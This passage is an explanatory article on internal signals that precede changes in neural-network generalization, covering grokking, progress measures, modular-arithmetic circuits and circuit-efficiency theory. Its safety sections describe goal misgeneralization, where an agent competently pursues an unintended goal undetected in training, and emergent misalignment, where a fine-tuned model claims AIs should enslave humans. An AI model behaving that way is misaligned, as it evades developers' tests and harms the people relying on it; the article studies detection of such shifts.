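# Internal Early Warnings That a Neural Network's Generalization Is About to Change

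## Delayed generalization and the idea of an internal early warning

An internal early warning is a quantity that changes during training before a neural network's behavior on new inputs does. Researchers compute it from the network's weights, its activations, or the loss landscape around the weights. Much of the work on these quantities began with a puzzle about very small networks that do arithmetic. It now interests people partly because of a concern in AI safety that a system could start pursuing different goals while still passing every test its developers give it.

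### Training runs, checkpoints and circuits

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training usually begins with random weights. At each step, an optimization algorithm runs the network on a batch of examples, computes the loss (a number that is large when the outputs are far from the desired ones) and adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. The loss landscape is the loss as a function of all the weights, pictured as a surface on which training moves mostly downhill.

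Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Researchers can reload a checkpoint months later to test it on new inputs or study its internals. A checkpoint stores the weights but not the activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes between a particular input and its output.

Training loss measures how well the network fits the examples it trains on. Test accuracy (many papers write "validation accuracy") is the share of correct answers on examples that the researchers held back. A network can have low training loss and still have low test accuracy, because there is more than one way to fit the training data. Suppose it trains on half of the addition table modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. It could store the answer to each equation separately, which is a memorizing solution, or it could compute the sum, which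 is a generalizing solution. Both bring the training error to zero. On the other half of the table, computing the sum always gives the right answer, while a network that only stored answers has to guess and is right about once in 97 tries. A single network can contain parts of both solutions.

A circuit is a part of a network whose weights together carry out an identifiable computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, formally defines it as a subgraph of the network's computational graph, where the nodes are components or features and the edges are the flow of information between them. Its standard example is the induction circuit in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. This circuit continues repeated patterns using two attention heads, which are components that move information from one position in a text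 to another. After the sequence A B C A B, the network predicts C because C followed the earlier A B.

### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI reported the puzzle about small networks in *Grokking* in January 2022. They had let one such network train far past the usual stopping point, by accident according to Quanta Magazine (2024). They trained their networks to fill in tables showing the results of an operation on two symbols, such as addition modulo 97 or the composition of permutations. Each table entry was written as an equation, and the networks trained on a random part of the equations and were tested on the rest. Every number appeared as an arbitrary symbol with no digits or order, so a network could learn what a symbol meant only from the equations in which it occurred.

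In the best-known run by Power and colleagues, a network learned division modulo 97, with half of the equations in the training set. Training accuracy came close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely moved until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. Meanwhile, test loss rose between roughly step 100 and step 100,000, which most practitioners would have read as ordinary overfitting and a reason to stop. They called the late jump in test accuracy grokking. The delay in this run is extreme because they left out weight decay (a pull on all weights toward zero) to stress how late generalization can begin. In their other experiments, weight decay was among the most effective ways to make a network generalize from less data.

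The length of the delay depends heavily on the amount of data. On one permutation task, when the training set held between 25% and 30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40 to 50%. With much larger training sets, the training and test curves ran close together, so there was little delay. Some networks never generalized within the training budget. For the operation *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, Power and colleagues saw only memorization, even with 95% of the table in the training set. These failures matter most for early warning because an engineer who saw perfect training accuracy and chance-level test accuracy halfway through the plateau could not have known from those two curves whether the network was about to generalize or never would.

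In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on tasks with images, language and molecules, and removed it from the arithmetic tasks where it had first appeared. The concept is harder to apply to large language models. As *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) points out, their pretraining, the long first stage on general text, takes roughly one pass over the data, so there is no long period in which the network keeps seeing a fixed set of examples it has already fitted.

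In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar. They trained small language models of 35 to 130 million weights, saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, and tested each checkpoint on pairs of sentences in which only one sentence is grammatical. They divided the pairs by whether the decisive phrase had appeared word for word in the training text. On five of the six grammatical phenomena that met their selection criteria, the models reached 80% accuracy on pairs with seen phrases before pairs with unseen ones. The training text may well have contained other phrases that follow the same grammatical rule, so this division is less strict than splitting an arithmetic table into training and test examples. Barez and colleagues add that nobody has yet shown that the quantitative findings from grokking experiments carry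 over to large-scale pretraining.

### Two goals with the same training record

In grokking, test accuracy eventually shows the change, because the test set includes inputs on which the memorizing and generalizing solutions give different answers. A change in generalization is harder to detect when the usual test set has no such inputs.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built one with CoinRun, a simple arcade game. In reinforcement learning, a network (the agent) acts in an environment and receives rewards, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. The CoinRun agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, which is the only reward, and ends the episode. A program generates the levels, so the agent has to learn to play the game rather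 than memorize a fixed sequence of moves. In the levels Langosco and colleagues used for training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

After training, they put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in new situations competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. If the agent had got stuck or died on the altered levels, that would have been a failure of capability, which is usually easier to notice and less dangerous because an incompetent agent is also less able to do harm.

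The reason that no amount of watching the agent in training could have exposed the problem is easy to state exactly. Let *R* be the reward for reaching the coin and *R′* an imaginary reward for reaching the right-hand end. On every training level the two places coincide, so any path τ through the level earns the same under both:

*R*(τ) = *R′*(τ) for every τ in training.

The training algorithm uses only observations, actions and rewards, and the rewards do not favor a coin-seeking agent over one that runs to the right. Researchers may also be unable to tell the two agents apart, since their scores, learning curves and video recordings can be identical. Testing on fresh levels from the same generator would not help, because the coin is at the right-hand end there too. With the arithmetic table, by contrast, held-out equations are enough to identify a network that has only memorized.

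Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* that two settings of a network's weights can both do well on the training data but behave differently on other inputs. Which one a training run reaches depends on the built-in biases of the architecture and training method, and on chance, such as the random starting weights.

Behavior can separate the two goals once someone moves the coin. Langosco and colleagues also distinguished two versions of the mistaken goal, "go to the wall" and "go right", by making the end wall permeable. The agent passed through the wall all 114 times it reached it. They also found that randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the misgeneralization. Each of these tests and remedies required someone to think of the particular confusion beforehand, which is not hard with a coin and a wall. For a system that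 does open-ended work, many goals may fit the training record, and many of those may not occur to anyone.

A learned goal here means the outcome that a trained system competently pursues, including on inputs where that outcome differs from the intended one. Shah and colleagues state that their definition does not require the network to represent a goal internally, so a search for the goal inside the network may find nothing. The CoinRun agent might have a representation that a probe could locate, or it might have only a collection of habits that together move it to the right.

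Emergent misalignment is a different kind of unwelcome generalization, in which fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset) on narrowly harmful data leads to broad harmful behavior. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and did not mention it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, but it also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of selected questions, most of them unrelated to code. For example, it asserted that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. With the later GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples openly asked for insecure code, say for teaching purposes. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues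 (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the misalignment as broad but uneven across test questions. Betley and colleagues stress that it is diffuse and not directed at any goal, unlike the CoinRun case. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts surveyed in advance failed to predict the result.

### Signals read back, signals in step and signals in advance

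Something inside a network could change before its behavior does, because networks with the same behavior can differ internally. Barez and colleagues note that two models with identical inputs and outputs may carry out radically different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut. If a generalizing circuit takes thousands of steps to form, and test accuracy stays flat for most of that time, then a measurement of the circuit should change before test accuracy does. The same might hold for whatever makes an agent run to the right. But the literature uses "precursor" and "early warning" for results of quite different strength, so it helps to distinguish three cases.

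A *retrospective* signal is one that researchers can compute only after they know how the finished network works. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) give a good example in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They studied a small transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113 and found that it adds using trigonometric functions at a handful of frequencies. They then measured how much of the computation those frequencies already carried at earlier checkpoints. Such a quantity is called a progress measure because it changes more smoothly than the behavior it underlies and shows how far that behavior's formation has advanced. It revealed that the circuit had been forming from about epoch 1,400 to epoch 9,400, while the test loss stayed flat. But no one could have computed it during training, because the choice of frequencies came from the end of the run. Nanda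 and colleagues say they lack a way to predict when the change will happen.

A *concurrent* signal changes together with the behavior. Induction circuits are the usual example. In the language models that Barez and colleagues discuss, these circuits form between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens (word pieces) of training text. In-context learning, the ability to predict better by drawing on earlier text, improves sharply in the same narrow window. This match is good evidence about what produces the ability, but it comes too late to serve as a warning. Concurrent signals are also easy to mistake for forecasts because their timing can correlate almost perfectly with when the change happens. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) compared 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seed. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs by when induction appeared exactly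 as well as an internal measurement did, but the rule gave a median of 50 steps' notice, while the internal measurement gave 975.

The internal measurement in that comparison is an *advance* signal, meaning that it changes before the behavior does and that researchers can compute it at the current checkpoint, without the finished network. Howe tracked an attention head that looks at the immediately preceding token. The induction circuit builds on this head, so the head is a precursor, an internal structure that forms before the capability that depends on it. The usefulness of an advance signal depends on its lead time (the number of training steps between the alarm and the change) and on how often it raises a false alarm in a run where the change never comes.

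How to classify a signal depends on both when the quantity changed and when someone could first have computed it. A plot of old checkpoints in which an internal measure rises before test accuracy shows only when the quantity changed, and most of the published evidence is of this type. Barez and colleagues report several mechanisms outside grokking that formed before the ability they support, including attention to sentence structure before accuracy on a grammar benchmark, and circuits for recalling facts before a rapid gain in factual knowledge. But they judge that nearly all demonstrations of internal change preceding behavior are retrospective, with the measure chosen after training and then applied to earlier checkpoints, and that such signals need to be tested on outcomes not yet observed before anyone relies on them.

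## Progress measures derived from a known mechanism

The term "progress measure" comes from experiments on a task even simpler than modular addition. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on sparse parity problems. Each input is a string of *n* values, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the values at *k* fixed positions. The network has to learn from labeled examples which positions matter.

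Suppose each string has 50 values and the label depends on positions 4, 17 and 31, one of 19,600 possible sets of three. A learner that uses positions 4, 17 and 30 has two of the three right but still predicts the label correctly exactly half the time. On random strings, the products over any two different sets of positions are uncorrelated, so getting only some of the positions right doesn't raise accuracy above chance.

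In most of the experiments, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long stretch and then rose quickly to 100%. The networks trained on fresh random strings at every step, so memorization cannot explain the delay. Barak and colleagues also found good evidence that training was not a random search for the right positions. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first step as on any later one, but none of a million training runs succeeded near the start. Training time also depended mainly on the starting weights, and much less on which examples were drawn.

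Their own explanation concerns the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the weights. Averaged over all strings, the gradient for a relevant position depends on a correlation with the *k* − 1 other relevant positions. For an irrelevant position, it depends on a correlation with *k* + 1 positions, and this correlation is smaller in the cases they could analyze. Each step therefore strengthens the weights on relevant positions slightly more than the others, long before the output improves. For one idealized network, they proved that the error stays above 49% for nearly all of the training time.

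To make this growth visible, they plotted how far the weights had moved from their starting values:

ρ(*t*) = the largest value of |*w*ᵢ(*t*) − *w*ᵢ(0)| over all weights *i*

This quantity rose gradually while accuracy stayed at chance, and its curve looked different when the network trained on pure noise. Barak and colleagues called it a progress measure. Researchers can compute it during a run from the starting and current weights alone, but it does not identify what the network is learning. Nanda and colleagues instead began by working out the algorithm that a trained network had learned.

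### How a small transformer adds modulo 113

The network was a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons. It received two numbers, *a* and *b*, and produced a score, called a logit, for each of the 113 possible answers. The network's answer was the one with the highest logit. It trained with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

The network's algorithm treats addition as rotation. If the numbers 0 to 112 are spaced equally around a circle, adding two numbers means adding their angles, and going past a full turn has the same effect as wrapping round to 0 after 112. The network uses several such circles, each with its own frequency *k*, and places the number *a* at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113.

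First, the embedding (the table that turns each input symbol into a list of values) supplies the sine and cosine of *wa* and *wb*. The attention heads and neurons then combine them with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* · cos *wb* − sin *wa* · sin *wb*

sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* · cos *wb* + cos *wa* · sin *wb*

Finally, the output weights compare this result with every candidate answer *c*:

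cos *w*(*a* + *b*) · cos *wc* + sin *w*(*a* + *b*) · sin *wc* = cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at angle zero, so the score is highest when *c* equals *a* + *b* modulo 113. The network sums these scores over its frequencies.

A smaller example is 5 + 4 modulo 7, which is 2. At frequency 1, neighboring numbers are 51.4° apart, so 5 is at 257.1°, with cosine −0.223 and sine −0.975, and 4 is at 205.7°, with cosine −0.901 and sine −0.434. The first identity gives 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223, and the second gives 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975. These are the cosine and sine of 102.9°, the angle of 2. Comparing this point with each candidate gives the first row of scores below. The second row repeats the calculation at frequency 2.

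| Candidate *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Either frequency alone picks out 2, but the two together do so by a much wider margin because they give high scores to different wrong answers. This matters a great deal with 113 numbers. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, almost as much as the right one, but −0.990 at frequency 35. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

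Several kinds of evidence indicate that the network works this way. A Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves, showed that the embedding had appreciable strength at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of those. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. A weighted sum of the five cosines of *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*) accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits. Replacing the network's logits with this sum lowered the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the part of the logits that the formula misses was slightly harming performance.

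Periodic patterns alone could be a by-product of some other computation. Ablation, which removes parts of the network's computation, provided a more convincing test. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything except those five lowered it by 70%. Removing from the neurons' output only the ten directions that carry the five cosines and five sines raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Four more networks, trained from other random seeds, used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, mostly different ones.

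### Restricted loss and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues made their two progress measures by repeating these ablations, which can be run at any saved checkpoint. For each candidate answer, the logits form a 113-by-113 grid, with a row for each value of *a* and a column for each value of *b*. A two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites the grid as a sum of waves in *a* and *b*.

*Restricted loss* is the loss computed from the generalizing circuit alone. The calculation keeps the constant term and 20 wave terms, four for each of the five key frequencies, and sets every other term to zero. Together, the 20 wave terms make up the cosines and sines of *w*(*a* + *b*). The definition does not limit the calculation to the training pairs, and the natural comparison is with the test loss. If restricted loss is low, the circuit could do the task by itself.

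*Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs after the five key frequencies are deleted from the logits. Deleting them badly damages a network that relies on the circuit but barely affects one that relies on memorization, because memorized answers should be spread thinly over all the frequencies. The measure uses only training pairs because memorization helps only on those.

The two measures divide the run into three phases.

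| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

During memorization, excluded loss falls with the training loss, so the network is fitting its examples without the key frequencies. Excluded loss then rises during circuit formation while the training loss stays flat, so the network relies less and less on memory and more on the circuit for its training answers. The sum of the squared weights falls over the same period, which suggests that weight decay is driving the change.

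Test accuracy climbs to nearly 100% only around epoch 10,000, early in cleanup, when weight decay is removing what is left of the memorized solution. The circuit is largely in place by then, but the memorized part still interferes with its output on new pairs. (A later section explains why a network keeps both for so long.)

Nanda and colleagues also tracked the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, to see how unevenly the weights' strength was distributed over the frequencies. In this run, it rose sharply during cleanup, at the same time as test accuracy, so it would have given little or no warning. The epoch number would not have been a reliable guide either. All five runs finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400, but the circuit formed and the cleanup happened at different times in each.

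### From addition to permutations

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) tested these measures on group composition to see whether they work beyond modular addition. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them to give an element of the set, subject to a few conditions. Addition modulo 113 is one example. Their main example was the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. The order matters, unlike in addition.

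The rotations generalize to matrices through a representation ρ, which assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their elements. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*), multiplies them to get ρ(*ab*), and scores each candidate *c* by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(*abc*⁻¹). The trace is largest when *c* = *ab*. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), so the earlier algorithm is a special case.

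The main network had one layer of 128 neurons and no attention. It learned two representations, sign and standard. The sign representation is +1 if a rearrangement amounts to an even number of swaps and −1 if it amounts to an odd number. The standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. Restricted loss is computed by keeping only the 17 directions in the neurons' activity that carry ρ(*ab*) for these two representations. Excluded loss is computed with those directions removed and only on training pairs, as before.

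The same three phases appeared on a much longer timescale. Memorization lasted until about epoch 2,000, circuit formation until 87,000 and cleanup until 120,000. Excluded loss rose throughout circuit formation. Restricted loss had begun to fall by the end of that phase, and test loss dropped only afterwards. The measures also worked as intended at the end of training on six other groups, with and without attention, though the fit was looser for addition. In attention-free networks that learned addition modulo 113, restricted loss averaged 0.0069 and test loss averaged 0.000016. Both are far below the 4.73 for uniform guessing, but the higher restricted loss means the discarded terms were evidently improving the networks' predictions.

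The sign representation is a more serious complication for early warning. In the main run it appeared around epoch 250, while the standard representation appeared around epoch 50,000. It encodes only whether a rearrangement is even or odd, which narrows 120 possible answers to 60, still far too many to solve the task. Chughtai and colleagues found that networks regularly learned the sign representation early, even in runs that never generalized. An alarm triggered by the first appearance of group structure would therefore have gone off in those runs too. Across 50 random seeds, networks varied in which other representations they learned and in how many.

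Some researchers also disagree about how the finished networks work. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, analyzed similar networks and described a different algorithm. It relies on cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides the larger group containing it. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) compares such explanations by whether they make it possible to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy with less work than checking every input, as a correct explanation should. The coset explanation had gaps that obstructed such a proof, while an alternative based on the matrices of a representation gave useful bounds for most of the trained networks. Any mistake in an explanation carries over to a progress measure derived from it, and explaining even a network of 128 neurons took more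 than one attempt.

### The clock and the pizza

Networks can also learn different algorithms for the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many small networks on addition modulo 59. Some used the method described above, called the clock, while others were equally accurate using a different method called the pizza.

The clock has to multiply values that come from *a* by values that come from *b*, which attention heads are well suited to do. Zhong and colleagues made a second kind of network with constant attention, which could only average the two numbers' points on the circle. The pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 6 and 10 all add up to 4 modulo 12. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoints of the first two pairs lie on the line from the center toward 2, and the midpoint of the third lies on the same line extended past the center. A network can therefore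 find the sum from the line the midpoint is on, which is like identifying a pair of opposite pizza slices.

The neurons do this by doubling the midpoint's angle. They need only absolute values, which are easy for them to compute, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by running the neuron layer on every possible input, and *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that this treats the layer itself as a black box. The resulting scores differ from the clock's by one factor:

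clock: cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

pizza: |cos *w*(*a* − *b*)/2| · cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

The extra factor, the midpoint's distance from the center, makes the pizza algorithm unreliable for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. For example, the midpoints of 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all fall at the center, although the three sums are different. Networks compensate by using several circles, since two numbers opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. One pizza network was right on 32.8% of pairs using a single circle and 91.4% using three.

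On isolated circles from that network, the clock formula explained about 75% of the variance in the logits, and the pizza formula explained more than 99%.

The two formulas imply that restricted loss would fall as a pizza circuit formed, just as it does for a clock, but would hide the pizza's characteristic weakness on nearly opposite inputs. Restricted loss keeps only waves in *a* + *b*. The pizza's extra factor depends on *a* − *b*, so the restriction replaces it with its average over all pairs, about 0.64. In the example modulo 7, the pizza at frequency 1 gives the correct answer a score of 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, because 6 and 3 are nearly opposite. After the restriction, both scores are about 0.64.

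Excluded loss is computed from the remainder, which is 0.26 for 5 + 4 and −0.42 for 6 + 3. The remainder therefore still favors the right answer for the first pair but counts against it for the second. Over the whole table, the average loss from the remainder alone cannot be better than uniform guessing, so excluded loss should rise as well. The attention-free networks of Chughtai and colleagues are consistent with this, with an average excluded loss of 5.95 for addition modulo 113. The pizza algorithm tends to appear in networks of this kind, although nobody had described it at the time.

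A measure built for the clock can thus give notice that *some* circuit based on these frequencies is forming, but it does not identify the algorithm. That requires other measurements. Zhong and colleagues proposed two:

- *Gradient symmetricity* is the average similarity between the effect of a small change to *a*'s embedding on a logit and the effect of the same change to *b*'s. It was 99% in their example of a pizza network and 33% in their clock network.
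- *Distance irrelevance* is the share of the variation in the correct answers' logits that remains among pairs with the same difference *a* − *b*. It was 0.17 for the pizza and 0.85 for the clock.

Neither measure needs a list of key frequencies, so researchers could track both during training. The second needs only the logits, not the weights.

Whether the clock and the pizza count as different mechanisms depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) presents both as versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem recovers a number from partial information about it. Each group of neurons with the same frequency narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and only the right answer is in every set. Restricted loss works for both mechanisms because it tests something they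 share.

These measures might not work for every network that learns to add. Zhong and colleagues found networks in which some circular embeddings may implement an algorithm called the Clock and others one called the Pizza, which should cause no difficulty. But only 34% of their one-layer transformers with perfect test accuracy met a strict criterion for circular embeddings, and in networks with two to four layers the figure was between 6% and 12%. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along lines or looping curves. Nobody has worked out the algorithms these networks use in the same detail, so it is not clear which terms a restricted loss should keep.

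### What has to be known in advance

The list of key frequencies from one trained network would be mostly wrong for the next run, because they vary between seeds. Nanda and colleagues note in a footnote that one can instead compute excluded loss separately for each of the 56 possible frequencies and take the largest value. The resulting curves were broadly similar, and an engineer could plot them while a new network trains. But the engineer would still have to know that networks learn this task with waves, which researchers discovered by reverse-engineering trained networks.

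Some tasks don't require even that. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) calculated before training where a network's embeddings would end up, using the same 120 rearrangements of five objects. They used only the multiplication table to derive which part of the 120-dimensional input space belongs to each representation, then looked for the smallest part that distinguishes all the elements. Two parts tied, with 16 dimensions each, and all 20 ordinary runs ended up favoring the same one.

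The progress measure, called alignment, is the fraction of the embeddings' squared size that lies in this target subspace. It starts at about 0.13, the level expected by chance. Ordinary runs memorized the training set within 400 steps and generalized at a median of 64,050 steps. Alignment rose during the delay, and its median was 0.55 at the first measurement after test accuracy reached 95%. The sign representation took up most of the delay and accounted for 96% of the generalizing part of the logits at step 10,000.

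Jeong and colleagues also intervened to check that alignment matters. When they paused runs at step 5,000 and rotated the embeddings toward the target, the networks generalized 2.4 times sooner. Rotating them equally far toward a random subspace sped up generalization by a factor of only 1.1. Networks confined to the target from the start generalized in 150 steps.

This method is an exception to the rule that someone must first understand the finished network. However, no fixed level of alignment marks the change, which weakens the method as a warning signal. Eight of the 20 runs generalized perfectly even though their alignment settled between 0.33 and 0.57, well below the median final value of 0.91. The method also needs a task whose full structure is known and visible in the inputs. Jeong and colleagues note that the construction does not apply if an ordinary encoder processes the inputs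 first, and that the target is undefined for tasks without algebraic structure.

For other tasks, researchers have to start from a trained network that already shows the behavior. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to understand a network that only adds two numbers. After that work, researchers can use the measure on later runs of the same task, provided that the new network learns a similar mechanism. If no network has shown the behavior yet, they have no finished mechanism from which to derive a measure.

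## Why test accuracy can lag behind a forming circuit

An internal measure can give advance warning only if the structure it tracks forms before that structure controls the network's output. In the network that learned addition modulo 113, the circuit grew for about 8,000 epochs while the test loss stayed flat. Researchers have proposed several explanations for this delay and disagree about how much changes inside a network while its test accuracy is not improving.

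### Two circuits, one output

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) start from the idea that a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit can contribute to the same logits at the same time. The training loss depends only on the sum of their contributions. Weight decay penalizes the parameter norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), so it favors the circuit that produces larger logits for the same norm, which they call the more efficient circuit.

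The settings of their small simulation make the arithmetic easy. Let *g* and *m* be the amounts that the generalizing and memorizing circuits add to the right answer's logit on a training example. The memorizing circuit needs twice as much norm to produce one unit of logit, and the weight-decay penalty is proportional to

*g*^(5/3) + 4*m*^(5/3)

The 4 is the square of the twofold difference in norm, and the exponent comes from an assumption about how fast a circuit's output grows with its weights. On a test input, the generalizing circuit adds *g* to the right answer and the memorizing circuit adds *m* to a wrong one. Suppose *g* and *m* always sum to 9, so the training loss never changes.

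| *g* | *m* | Penalty | Answer on test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 155.8 | wrong |
| 4 | 5 | 68.6 | wrong |
| 5 | 4 | 54.9 | right |
| 8 | 1 | 36.0 | right |
| 9 | 0 | 38.9 | right |

Between the first two rows, the generalizing circuit grows from nothing to almost half of the logit and the penalty falls by more than half, yet test accuracy stays at zero. Test accuracy changes only when *g* exceeds *m*. The best split is 8 to 1 because the penalty rises faster than the logit. Raising *g* from 8 to 9 adds 6.9 to the penalty, while raising *m* from 0 to 1 adds only 4.

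For a delay to occur, the generalizing circuit must form more slowly as well as be more efficient. In the simulation, it formed slowly because it started much weaker, and it stayed negligible until about step 2,500. When both circuits started equally strong, the test loss fell along with the training loss, and when the generalizing circuit was less efficient, the test loss never fell. Varma and colleagues leave open why generalizing circuits form slowly in real networks.

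They also followed both circuits in a real transformer learning modular addition, by splitting its logits into a trigonometric part and a remainder, much as restricted and excluded loss do. In one randomly picked run, training accuracy was perfect by step 200, and the generalizing part was larger than the remainder by about step 1,500. Test loss didn't begin to fall until step 3,500. This 2,000-step gap is probably an overestimate, because the split tends to attribute some of the memorizing circuit's output to the generalizing circuit.

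### Critical dataset size

A generalizing circuit can handle additional training examples without more norm, but a memorizing circuit needs more norm to store them. Varma and colleagues confirmed this by comparing networks trained on random labels, which a network can only memorize, with networks that relied almost entirely on the trigonometric method. The two circuits should therefore be equally efficient at some critical dataset size.

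In the example above, the best ratio of *g* to *m* is the cube of the memorizing circuit's relative norm. It is 8 to 1 when memorizing takes twice the norm that generalizing does, 1 to 1 when it takes the same norm, and 1 to 8 when it takes half. The strength of weight decay doesn't affect the ratio because it multiplies the whole penalty. In the last case, where there is too little data, the generalizing circuit could supply a ninth of the logit indefinitely without ever correcting a test answer, so an alarm triggered by its presence would be false.

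The theory led to two predictions that nobody had tested. The first was *ungrokking*. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the whole addition table, then continued training on a small subset of it. When the subset was small enough, test accuracy fell from perfect to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed perfect. This happened at almost the same subset size for different strengths of weight decay, as the theory predicts. Generalization can therefore get worse without any new data or any change in training accuracy.

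The second was *semi-grokking*, in which a network trained on a dataset near the critical size settles on a mixture of the two circuits and reaches middling test accuracy. The theory allowed this outcome but did not require it. Of 200 runs, each trained on 1,500 to 2,050 of the 12,769 pairs, at least six clearly ended this way. Others paused partway, and one stayed at about 55% for 10 million epochs before rising to 100%.

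The critical size is only approximate. One network trained from scratch on roughly 2,000 pairs ended at about 70% test accuracy, whereas networks that had already generalized still managed 70% with 800 to 1,000 pairs. The theory also depends on weight decay, but some networks grok without it. Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent itself also favors efficient circuits, and that weight decay strengthens this preference.

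### Lazy and rich training

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on addition modulo 23 without weight decay. The network grokked while its parameter norm rose, so a shrinking norm cannot explain this result.

Their own account concerns features, the intermediate quantities that a network computes from its input. In *lazy* training, the weights move so little that the features stay almost as they were at the start. The output is then approximately linear in the change of the weights *w* from their starting values *w*₀:

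*f*(*w*, *x*) ≈ *f*(*w*₀, *x*) + ∇*f*(*w*₀, *x*) · (*w* − *w*₀)

In *lazy* training, the gradient ∇*f*(*w*₀, *x*) acts as a fixed set of features. A network can fit its training examples with these features, but it will generalize poorly if they do not suit the task. In *rich* training, the features change. Kumar and colleagues propose that a network groks when it first fits the data lazily and only later learns better features.

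Multiplying a network's output by a constant α controls how lazy its training is. When α is large, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the training data, so the features hardly move. In experiments, lowering α smoothly shortened the delay in test accuracy and eventually removed it, even in the kind of one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. Large initial weights have the same effect as a large α, which may be why earlier researchers connected the delay with the weight norm.

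On a strict reading of this account, the features do not start to change until test accuracy is about to rise. An internal measure would then have little to detect during the plateau, so it could give little early warning.

### Representation and readout

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, tested that reading by dividing each network into two parts, *f*(*x*) = *W*φ(*x*). The encoder φ turns an input into a list of values, its representation. The readout *W*, which is the final layer, turns the representation into logits. They used four kinds of measurement:

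- *Critical dimension* is roughly the smallest number of dimensions to which one can randomly project the representations and still have at least an even chance of separating the classes with a flat boundary. A low value means that the encoder separates the classes well.
- *Manifold geometry* describes the cloud of points formed by inputs with the same label, including its radius, its dimension and its alignment with other clouds. It helps explain why the critical dimension changes.
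- *Linear probe accuracy* is the accuracy of a new final layer trained on the frozen representation. If it is much higher than the network's own accuracy, the readout is making poor use of what the encoder provides.
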